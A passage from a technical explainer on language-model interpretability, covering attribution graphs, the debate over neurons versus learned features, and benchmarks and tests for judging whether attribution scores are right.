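The last row of the table gives more reason to doubt the graphs. The agreement of 0.8 holds one layer after the change, but the discrepancies grow considerably over later layers. Training a larger CLT didn't help. It improved the reconstruction of normal activations but made the predicted size of the response less accurate. So a short link in a graph is much more trustworthy than a chain through the whole model, unless someone has tested the chain by intervention.

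The companion paper reports that the team got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies come from that quarter, so they make the method look more reliable than it is on a new prompt.

### What the graph leaves out

Holding the attention patterns constant hides every effect that works by changing which tokens a head attends to. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it correctly continued with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly on attention. A graph of the Mary prompt would miss even more, because the S-inhibition heads work by reducing the name movers' attention to "John". The graph could show the model copying "Mary" but not why it copied that name rather than "John". The intervention checks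 can't reveal these effects either, since they also keep attention patterns at their original values.

Nobody can label the error nodes, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so influence cannot be traced back past them. For one representative prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens through cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders. The rest started in error nodes.

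The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. According to the companion paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. On a question about Michael Jordan, the declining features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. To find them, a researcher has to compare that graph with one for an unfamiliar name.

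The CLT's shortcuts can also hide steps that the original model performs. On the Copenhagen prompt, the ordinary transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other in turn over several layers. The CLT merges these steps, so if the original model does work this way, the CLT's graph oversimplifies the computation.

Finally, each graph explains one token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold on every prompt by multiplying one feature's output direction with another's input direction. Many of the strongest connections made no sense because they joined features that are never active together and so never affect each other. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed many of these, but it also ranked some connections highly that had almost no direct weight. The approach worked best on a narrow task,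 using 10,000 addition problems and only the features active on them.

### Explaining where attention goes

A head's match scores can be split between features too, because the query and the key both come from residual streams that the learned features approximately rebuild. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this to give credit to pairs of features, one at each position:

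match score ≈ Σ_s Σ_t a_s a_t · (W_Q d_s) · (W_K d_t)

Here d_s is the direction of a feature at the query's position, d_t is the direction of a feature at the key's position, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. For example, suppose a name mover attends from the end of the Mary prompt, where a feature that represents "the repeated name came second" has an activation of 3. At the first "John", a feature that represents "second name" has an activation of 2, and the head's matrices give this pair of features a weight of −0.5. The pair then contributes 3 × 2 × (−0.5) = −3 to the match score for "John", which partly explains why the head attends elsewhere.

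The number of terms grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions. The sum also explains only the match score, not the attention weight, which depends on the scores of all the other positions too. Researchers are still working on the problem, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability data, lists a release called "Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention" from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

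### Back to neurons

Learned features take a lot of computation to train, and they leave unexplained reconstruction errors. Neurons are already part of the model, so a graph built from all of them would have no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons in the 18-layer model, setting those below an activation threshold to zero. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and ordinary transcoders were both much more interpretable than the thresholded neurons and reproduced the model much better.

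Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found instead that MLP neurons explain a model's behaviour about as sparsely as SAE features do. They built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits directly through neurons, applied it to prompts like the Dallas example, and found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state. Part of the disagreement may come from how each team selected neurons, since a threshold keeps the most active neurons, whereas attribution keeps those that affect the chosen output.

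The threshold rule has another weakness in newer models such as Llama and Qwen, whose neurons have a gate. Such a neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and its activation is

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

If g·x is 3 and u·x is −2, the activation is 2.86 × (−2) = −5.7. The neuron adds −5.7 times its output vector w to the residual stream. So one neuron can push in two opposite directions, which researchers call its poles and which may have unrelated meanings. A rule that sets low activations to zero would delete one pole entirely.

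### Goodfire's essay and paper

Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, argues in the essay that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition. According to a Newsroom America report on the essay (2026), he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that they share. The best-known circuit for superposition, which he found with Chris Olah in 2019, seemed to spread a car concept over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that appears to do this.

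He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Neurons stayed easy to interpret in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that a network with too few neurons mixes unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

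The essay's evidence for language models is only preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. In his account, many apparent exceptions are offshoots of a neuron's main job. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent.

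This account is plausible when researchers can watch the neuron develop during training, but with some imagination, a person can find a link between almost any two topics after the fact. The estimate of 90% would be more convincing if the raters had also judged artificial mixtures of unrelated texts without knowing which were artificial.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) describes more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small groups of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The paper reports three main results.

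- **Few neurons matter at a time.** Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass increased the model's loss, the usual measure of prediction error, by 2.9%.
- **Most neurons have one dominant role.** Tigges and colleagues traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and then grouped the cases. Most neurons had a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
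- **Short descriptions predict activations.** AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. A second model used it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that any simulation in their set-up could have repaired.

The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons. But telling a relevant passage from random text is a fairly easy test. The description "American geography" might pass this test even if the neuron responds specifically to Colorado. The 73% result is better evidence because that test requires predicting activations token by token, but it covers only strong activations.

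### Reading what a neuron writes

Most earlier studies judged a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. This is simpler because a neuron always adds the same vector w, scaled by its activation.

To translate w into words they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced earlier in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens starts from the gradients that describe how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the final vectors at the same position and later ones. It averages them over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

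J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over all positions t, all positions t′ ≥ t, and all prompts

Multiplying w by J_ℓ and then by the model's readout matrix W_U gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that w tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so it assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer.

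An attribution score uses the gradient on one prompt, so it can describe what happened on that prompt, while the J-lens averages over many contexts and describes a general tendency. If a vector raises the logit of "Austin" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is zero, even though the vector changes the logit every time. The lens can also label vectors only with single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their version of the lens groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and gives little weight to the groups with poor results. It also computes the gradients with relevance propagation rules, like those in AttnLRP.

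A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows why a neuron's effect on the output matters. It pushes the output toward "John" both on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it seem unrelated, and an automated description of them doesn't mention John, but its effect on the output is consistent. It produces this effect with negative activations, so the threshold rule would have removed it.

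Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to neurons by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers:

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| One neuron mixes unrelated concepts | A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
| Representations change from layer to layer | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
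| Facts are spread over too many neurons to read | Making the model get a fact wrong usually took many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact |

The first result covers only concepts that a neuron adds at once. A neuron that adds one concept with its positive pole on one prompt and an unrelated one with its negative pole on another would not count as a mixture. The result also relies partly on reading each output with the J-lens, so it is weakest for early layers and for anything a single word can't express, such as grammatical structure. Still, it is enough to meet the objection that matters most for attribution. If a neuron gets a high score for raising the logit of "John", knowing that its output means "John" is useful even when the texts that activate it seem unrelated.

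The third result means that a single neuron's score can understate its group's role, as happens with backup heads. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests the use of neurons in safety work, such as detecting harmful text.

### The critics

Several researchers think Goodfire has overstated its case, and Newsroom America reports the views of two of them at second hand. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both could be right even if most neurons have a single function, because knowing what each part does doesn't explain how the parts work together.

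inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim about sparsity on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They kept the strongest neurons on each token and measured how many a model needs if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%, the same limit as in Goodfire's result. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed goes up in every family without experts:

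| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps 7.8% of the active neurons, but this figure excludes one expert that processes every token, which they left untouched. inneratom-ai found that the rule keeps about 18% when that expert's neurons are included, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, since each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as routing did. This may not apply to the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on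 the token's identity.

These counts make it harder to turn readable neurons into a readable explanation, though they don't contradict the claim that each neuron has one main job. Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT uses 235 features per token, while the largest Gemma needs 286,000 neurons. That comparison favors the CLT, because the CLT reproduces its model much less accurately. The neuron counts also cover everything needed to predict every token well, whereas an explanation of one answer needs only the neurons that affect that answer. Arora and colleagues' small circuits suggest that far fewer neurons can be enough for that.

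testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, turns to the purpose of the research, which is largely to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected. Average loss on ordinary text is a weak test of that. A weak activation that hardly ever matters could still decide the answer on a rare prompt.

Older evidence also counts against giving credit to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the directions along which activations vary most were easier to interpret than neurons and captured more of what the network does. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 suggests that results from such old architectures may not carry over to newer ones.

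### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would compare neurons and learned features on the same model and the same prompts. It would explain each answer using the same number of neurons as features, then test how well each explanation predicts the effect of changing those units in the original model. Most existing results cover only neurons or only features, or compare the two by how well people can label them. Labels are weak evidence on their own. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Both kinds of explanation should therefore have to outperform the same procedure run on an untrained model.

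Superposition itself needs a different test, because it predicts that some later neuron recovers a concept from a combination of neurons that each represent something else. If researchers found many such circuits in current language models and confirmed them with interventions, neurons would be the wrong units for those concepts. The case for training a separate dictionary of features would be much weaker if a broad search found none. inneratom-ai plan to test Cammarata's 90% estimate with a labelling study, though any such figure will depend on how the raters treat weak activations and related meanings.

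## How can anyone tell whether an attribution is right?

Nobody can look up the true attribution for a model's answer, so researchers test scores indirectly. Attribution patching is the easiest case, because each score estimates the result of an experiment that can be run. Zhang and Wang derived a limit on the error that remains after a curvature correction, but the limit also needs checking because it depends on a constant they had to estimate. It held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B.

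Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP divide a number into shares, and no run of the model returns the correct shares. Researchers can only test whether the scores have the consequences that correct scores should have:

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Whether the highest-scoring words affect the output most |
| Planted evidence | Whether credit goes to the text that contains the answer |
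| Known mechanism | Whether the scores find parts that someone built into the model |
| Scrambled weights | Whether the scores depend on what the model learned |
| Circuit benchmarks | Whether the highest-scoring parts can reproduce the behaviour alone |
| Resampling | Whether other prompts of the same kind give the same result |

### Deleting the important words

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring text first and records how fast the original output becomes unlikely. The best-known version is named RISE, after the 2018 method for image classifiers it was introduced with. Walker and Ewetz apply it to language models by replacing the prompt's sentences, one after another, with end-of-sequence tokens. The RISE score is the area under the resulting curve of probabilities, and lower is better.

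Suppose the prompt is "Tom has 3 apples. It is raining. Tom buys 4 more. How many apples does Tom have?" and the model answers "7" with a probability of 0.90. Method A ranks the purchase first, then the 3 apples, the question and the rain. Method B ranks them in the opposite order.

| Sentences removed | Probability of "7", method A's order | Probability of "7", method B's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
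| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each step covers a quarter of the text. The area for method A is 0.25 × (0.475 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.21, where 0.475 is the average of the first and last values. The area for method B is 0.53, so method A does better.

RISE uses only the order of the scores. MAS (magnitude aligned scoring) adds a penalty when the share of credit removed so far differs from the share of the total fall so far. Removing the sentence about the purchase causes 0.70 of the total fall of 0.85, or about 82%. A method that gives that sentence 80% of the credit therefore does better on MAS than one that gives it 40%, even if both rank the sentences in the same order.

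An insertion test starts with an empty prompt and adds the text back, most important first. Its results often disagree with those of a deletion test. Huang and Chan ran both on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, measuring how often the model's verdict on the film flipped. Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than random scores at deletion (0.169 against 0.177, higher is better) and clearly better at insertion (0.128 against 0.172, lower is better).

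The main objection to these tests is that text with words removed is unlike anything the model was trained on. When the probability of "7" falls, the cause may be the missing fact or the strange input. For example, three end-of-sequence tokens in a row may make a model behave oddly, whatever words they replaced. One remedy is to have a second language model fill each gap with a plausible word, but that word adds information of its own.

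Deletion tests also favour methods that resemble them. Value Zeroing, for example, blanks one token's representation at a time and measures the change in the output. Huang and Chan note that this method should in theory set the upper limit on a test that measures changes in probability. Value Zeroing took 45 seconds per review, while gradient times input took 0.6 seconds.

### Keeping the same amount of text

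Soft-NS and Soft-NC are meant to reduce the damage to the text by blanking tokens at random, with the scores as probabilities. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying, so a good method should leave the output nearly unchanged. Soft-NC instead removes that token 80% of the time, so a good method should change the output a lot. Both metrics compare the change in output with the change caused by blanking the whole prompt.

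As with HETA's large lead on Soft-NC, the problem is that a method's average score determines how much of the text remains. A method that gives every word a score of 0.9 keeps nearly the whole review in Soft-NS, even though it hasn't identified which words matter. On the film reviews, Huang and Chan found that random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18.

Their fix is to raise each score to a power α, chosen so that every method has the same average, π. For instance, the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53, and their order is unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve, calling the new measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. For six methods on the film reviews, the ranking turns almost upside down:

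| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores fall from second place to last, while attention and Value Zeroing rise from the bottom to the top.

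Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines attention match scores with gradients. It has the best average π-Soft-NC over five datasets on both Llama and Mistral, but on Mistral the lead is only 0.520 to 0.517. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model separately, based on the same measures they then report. The other methods didn't have this advantage.

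Random scores do well once the amount of text is equal, which is more worrying for the whole field. On π-Soft-NC, they beat Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and plain gradients for Llama on the film reviews. For Mistral, they tie with Integrated Gradients at 0.499 when averaged over the five datasets. The real methods beat random scores on π-Soft-NS, but mostly when more than half the text remains. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the model needs a lot of context to do the task or because the methods put the top few words in the wrong order.

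### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to build test inputs in which the relevant text is known in advance. For HETA, Pramanik and colleagues joined a science passage to an irrelevant story. Walker and Ewetz inserted distractors between the sentences of maths problems and checked whether the attribution went to the original sentences. Their measure, attribution coverage, counts the original sentences whose share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With four original sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a sentence counts if its share is between 12.5% and 37.5%.

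This test is fairly easy, since each distractor is just the words "Unrelated sentence." It also assumes that the model uses all the original sentences about equally. If a model had memorised Tom's problem and could answer from the first sentence alone, a correct attribution would fail the test. Planted evidence is a good guide to the model's behaviour only if the model uses the text as a sensible reader would.

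Building the mechanism into the model avoids that assumption. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do the Mary task through a circuit chosen in advance. They then measured how often a connection inside the circuit gets a higher score than one outside it, where guessing would give about 0.5. Attribution patching reached 0.73, and a version that averages gradients at points between the two runs' activations reached 0.81.

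Exact patching of one connection at a time scored only 0.28, so it usually ranked the built-in connections below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for exact patching's uneven results: they had to use fewer examples for it, and testing connections one at a time can miss their combined effects. Too few examples should pull a score toward 0.5 rather than below it, so the second reason seems more likely here. However, a network trained to follow a prescribed circuit may be tidier than one that learned the task by itself.

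### Scrambling the weights

An attribution that explains what a model learned should change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomizing the weights layer by layer and recomputing the attributions. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same picture. They were mostly tracing edges in the image, which looked convincing because objects have edges.

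The same problem can arise with text. A method that always favoured names and rare words would give the same sensible-looking scores on the Mary prompt whether or not the model was scrambled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that learned features and causal analyses can also mislead in this way.

A method that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing is only weak evidence that its attributions are right. Attention rollout passes because its scores depend on the weights, yet it did worse than random scores in deletion tests on Llama 2.

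### A benchmark for circuits

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses the same models and prompts to compare methods for scoring a model's internal parts. It has four tasks: Mary-type prompts, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the test data is private, and the Mary-type prompts in that part use names that don't appear in the public data.

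To test a set of scores, the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections and patches all the others with their values from a reference prompt. It then computes

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit has everything patched. On the Mary prompt, m is about 3.56 for the model and −3.56 for the empty circuit. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.78 has a faithfulness of 5.34 / 7.12 = 0.75. A circuit that leaves out the heads that write against "Mary" might reach 5.34, which gives 1.25.

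Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and compute two scores from the resulting curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. The circuit with a faithfulness of 1.25 prefers "Mary" more strongly than the model does, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. CPR is better for finding the parts that help with a task, while CMD is better for understanding how the model does the task, including the parts that hurt its performance.

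These are the CMD scores for the three cases in which they could also run exact patching:

| Method | Mary-type prompts, GPT-2 small | Mary-type prompts, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| With gradients averaged between the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
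| With gradients averaged between the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| A learned mask (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Averaging gradients between the inputs does best overall on both measures. Information Flow Routes does worse than random scores in three of the eleven combinations of model and task.

Combining methods helps further. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and a learned mask, and achieved a better CPR than exact patching in all three cases above. Another team recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. Its CMD was very good on most tasks, but worse than plain attribution patching's on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B (0.45 against 0.09).

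MIB's second track bears on the choice between neurons and learned features. It tests whether patching a set of features has the same effect as changing one variable in a simple hand-written algorithm, such as the position of the right answer. On easy science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, directions trained by distributed alignment search matched the algorithm's answer-position variable 74% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 69% for the best selection of ordinary vector entries and 55% for the best selection of sparse autoencoder features.

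### Training the scores directly

If the goal is a ranking of components that does well at every circuit size, a researcher can train the ranking for exactly that. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, do this by giving each component a score that starts at zero, leaving the model's weights alone and repeating these steps:

1. Choose a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
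2. Turn each score s into a weight between 0 and 1, using sigmoid(s + c) with c chosen so that the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's activation mixed from two sources, its own computation in proportion to its weight and its value from the reference run for the rest.
4. Measure how well the behaviour survives, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

For example, with scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A larger budget raises all three, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

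The method still uses gradients, but it learns the scores instead of computing them directly from the gradients. After one step of ordinary gradient descent from zero, the expected scores are those of Integrated Gradients, with more weight on the middle of the path and the average subtracted. Later steps measure each component while others are already partly patched, so interactions between components can affect the ranking.

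This method takes surprisingly little compute. Scoring whole heads and MLP layers takes 500 backward passes, while Integrated Gradients with ten points takes 1,000 to 10,000 on the 100 to 1,000 examples Arora and colleagues used for it. Scoring connections takes 5,000. Older methods that learn a separate mask for each circuit size need about 50 times as much compute to cover the same range of sizes.

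Matryoshka attribution leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This is less impressive as an explanation than as a benchmark result, because a circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score 1. On the Mary prompt, a faithfulness of 5.6 would mean a logit difference of about 36 instead of 3.56. The same circuits must also average at least 4.6 on CMD, where random ones score about 0.7, because CMD measures the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, which can't be smaller than the gap between the curve's average and 1. The method was trained to make the logit difference as large as possible, and it evidently did so partly by patching away parts of the model that oppose the answer.

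Arora and colleagues themselves criticize CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. Half the area also comes from circuits that keep more than half the model, where a random order already scores about 0.25. They propose compactness instead, which measures how often a circuit still favours the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight. On compactness, Matryoshka attribution is ahead of Integrated Gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component. A version trained more on small budgets beats Integrated Gradients on compactness but has a lower CPR than the standard version.

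A ranking trained on the test shows which parts are enough to preserve a behaviour, including on prompts outside the training data. The rankings also carry over between related tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rankings for subtraction, addition and calculations with months all give high places to the same two attention heads, which earlier work had found by other means. But a set of parts can be enough for an answer without being what the model normally relies on. Trained directions in distributed alignment search have the same weakness. The scores also describe a whole dataset, so they can't explain why the model gave one particular answer.

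### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

People often use attribution scores to infer how the output responds to small changes to the actual input. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in 2024 that a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, can do no better than guessing at this task. The class includes Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score its own function would give it.

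One input is enough to see the problem. Each of these functions is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so completeness forces a score of 1 on all of them:

| Shape of the function | Score at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Rises steadily | 1 | Raises the output |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls steadily | 1 | Lowers the output |

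Linearity extends this to many inputs, because adding such functions together leaves each input's score unchanged. Suppose someone uses a rule to decide from the scores whether raising an input would raise the output. If we add the rule's success rate on inputs where it would to its success rate on inputs where it wouldn't, the total in the worst case is at most 1, which is what flipping a coin achieves.

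The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to contain such bends, which include neural networks but not linear models. It describes the worst case, so it doesn't prove that the scores mislead on any particular language model. It also doesn't address the question these methods were designed to answer, which is how to divide the difference between the input and the reference.

Someone who wants to know the effect of small changes can use the plain gradient, which isn't complete, or change the input and rerun the model. Arora and colleagues point out that Matryoshka attribution also escapes the theorem. Adding 5 to every score leaves its masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning and the method isn't complete. It isn't linear either, because a component trained alone always gets a weight equal to the budget and its score stays at zero. They add that Bilodeau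 and colleagues had called for methods that optimize directly for the user's task. Escaping the theorem removes only one reason for doubt, and the method still needs evidence that its task is the right one.

### Would other prompts give the same circuit?

A circuit that passes every test above might still depend on the particular prompts used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this dependence in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on Mary-type prompts, subject–verb agreement and choosing a later year. They sampled prompts with replacement from each original dataset to make 100 new ones, and searched for the circuit again on each.

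They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.56 over all models and tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.79 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. These last two averages cover different tasks, since nobody paraphrased the agreement prompts, so they don't show that rewording prompts matters less than resampling them.

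Part of the variation is in the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce these errors to roughly 5% and 10% of the average, but even a small error can change whether a connection near the cutoff is included in the circuit.

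The choice of settings can matter more than the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 28 connections for choosing a later year. With a different way of averaging and a different replacement value, they found a circuit of 10, and only three connections were in both (an index of 0.086). Yet the two circuits were about equally accurate, with outputs that differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts. On Mary-type prompts, two settings produced circuits with a single connection in common. This is weaker evidence, because both circuits' outputs differed from the model's on 69% of prompts, and there is no particular reason for two inaccurate circuits to be alike.

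Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, though they stress that the threshold is tentative. They also recommend varying the reference input. When they used random noise as the reference in GPT-2 small, the circuits changed with the amount of noise. These tests don't show whether several different circuits are equally correct or the search is just noisy, and more data would help only if the search is noisy.

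Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate these causes. Their better estimator, CEAP, substantially reduces the variation from resampling, so that variation is largely noise. Variation from rewording has a different cause, since prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. Wu et al. also consider the large swings in faithfulness between prompts mostly harmless, because the worst values often come from how the measure is defined. If the full model and the empty circuit give nearly the same logit difference on a prompt, the denominator of a ratio like MIB's is close to zero, and the ratio can be enormous even for a good circuit.

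## Why does writing one token at a time make attribution harder?

GPT-2 small completes the Mary prompt with a single token, which it computes from the prompt alone. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. This makes attribution harder because there are thousands of outputs to explain, much of the credit goes to text the model wrote itself, and gradients can't pass through the choice of each token.

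### The number of targets

A backward pass computes gradients for only one target, so a gradient method needs at least one pass per token to explain each token of a response separately. Each pass runs through all the preceding text, so for M response tokens in a context of N tokens, the computation grows with M × N.

Walker and Ewetz run Integrated Gradients with 20 points per token, so a 5,000-token response needs 5,000 × 20 = 100,000 backward passes. The forward passes are less of a problem because, once the response exists, a model can process all of it in parallel and return every token's probability in one pass. *TPA* (2025) uses this shortcut to detect hallucinations. If all the tokens share the same path, 20 forward passes are enough, but all 100,000 backward passes are still needed.

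Pan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token response. That figure may be extrapolated, because the method ran out of memory on their longer texts. Information Flow Routes took over 38 minutes with a prompt of only 100 tokens, or roughly half a second per response token. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, took under 20 seconds because it treats the whole response as one target.

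When researchers measure attribution by deleting text, the number of runs depends on the length of the prompt, not the response, because one run with part of the prompt missing gives the change in probability for every response token. Deleting one token at a time from a 32,000-token prompt would still take 32,000 runs. Pan and colleagues delete whole sentences instead, which they say typically makes these methods 20 to 50 times faster.

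Computing gradients also takes a lot of memory. When a model only generates text, it can discard most activations after each layer and keep just the keys and values. A backward pass needs the activations from every layer, so a program must store or recompute them. The attention weights are the biggest problem because their number grows with the square of the sequence length. At 5,000 tokens, each head has 25 million weights, so the 1,152 heads of Qwen3 8B need about 58 GB at two bytes per weight.

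Recomputing the weights when they are needed avoids most of this. Pan and colleagues tested recomputation on FlashTrace, which uses the attention weights of every layer but no gradients. With Qwen3 4B and a 2,048-token context, it reduced peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB but took 42% longer. Integrated Gradients ran out of memory on most of their retrieval prompts, which had only about 1,000 tokens, on a machine with 400 GB of graphics memory. A single backward pass at that length should fit easily. The implementation they adapted probably processed many points at once, so the failure is weak evidence about gradients in general.

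### One target for the whole response

The simplest way to avoid thousands of runs is to add up the log-probabilities of all the response tokens and explain the total:

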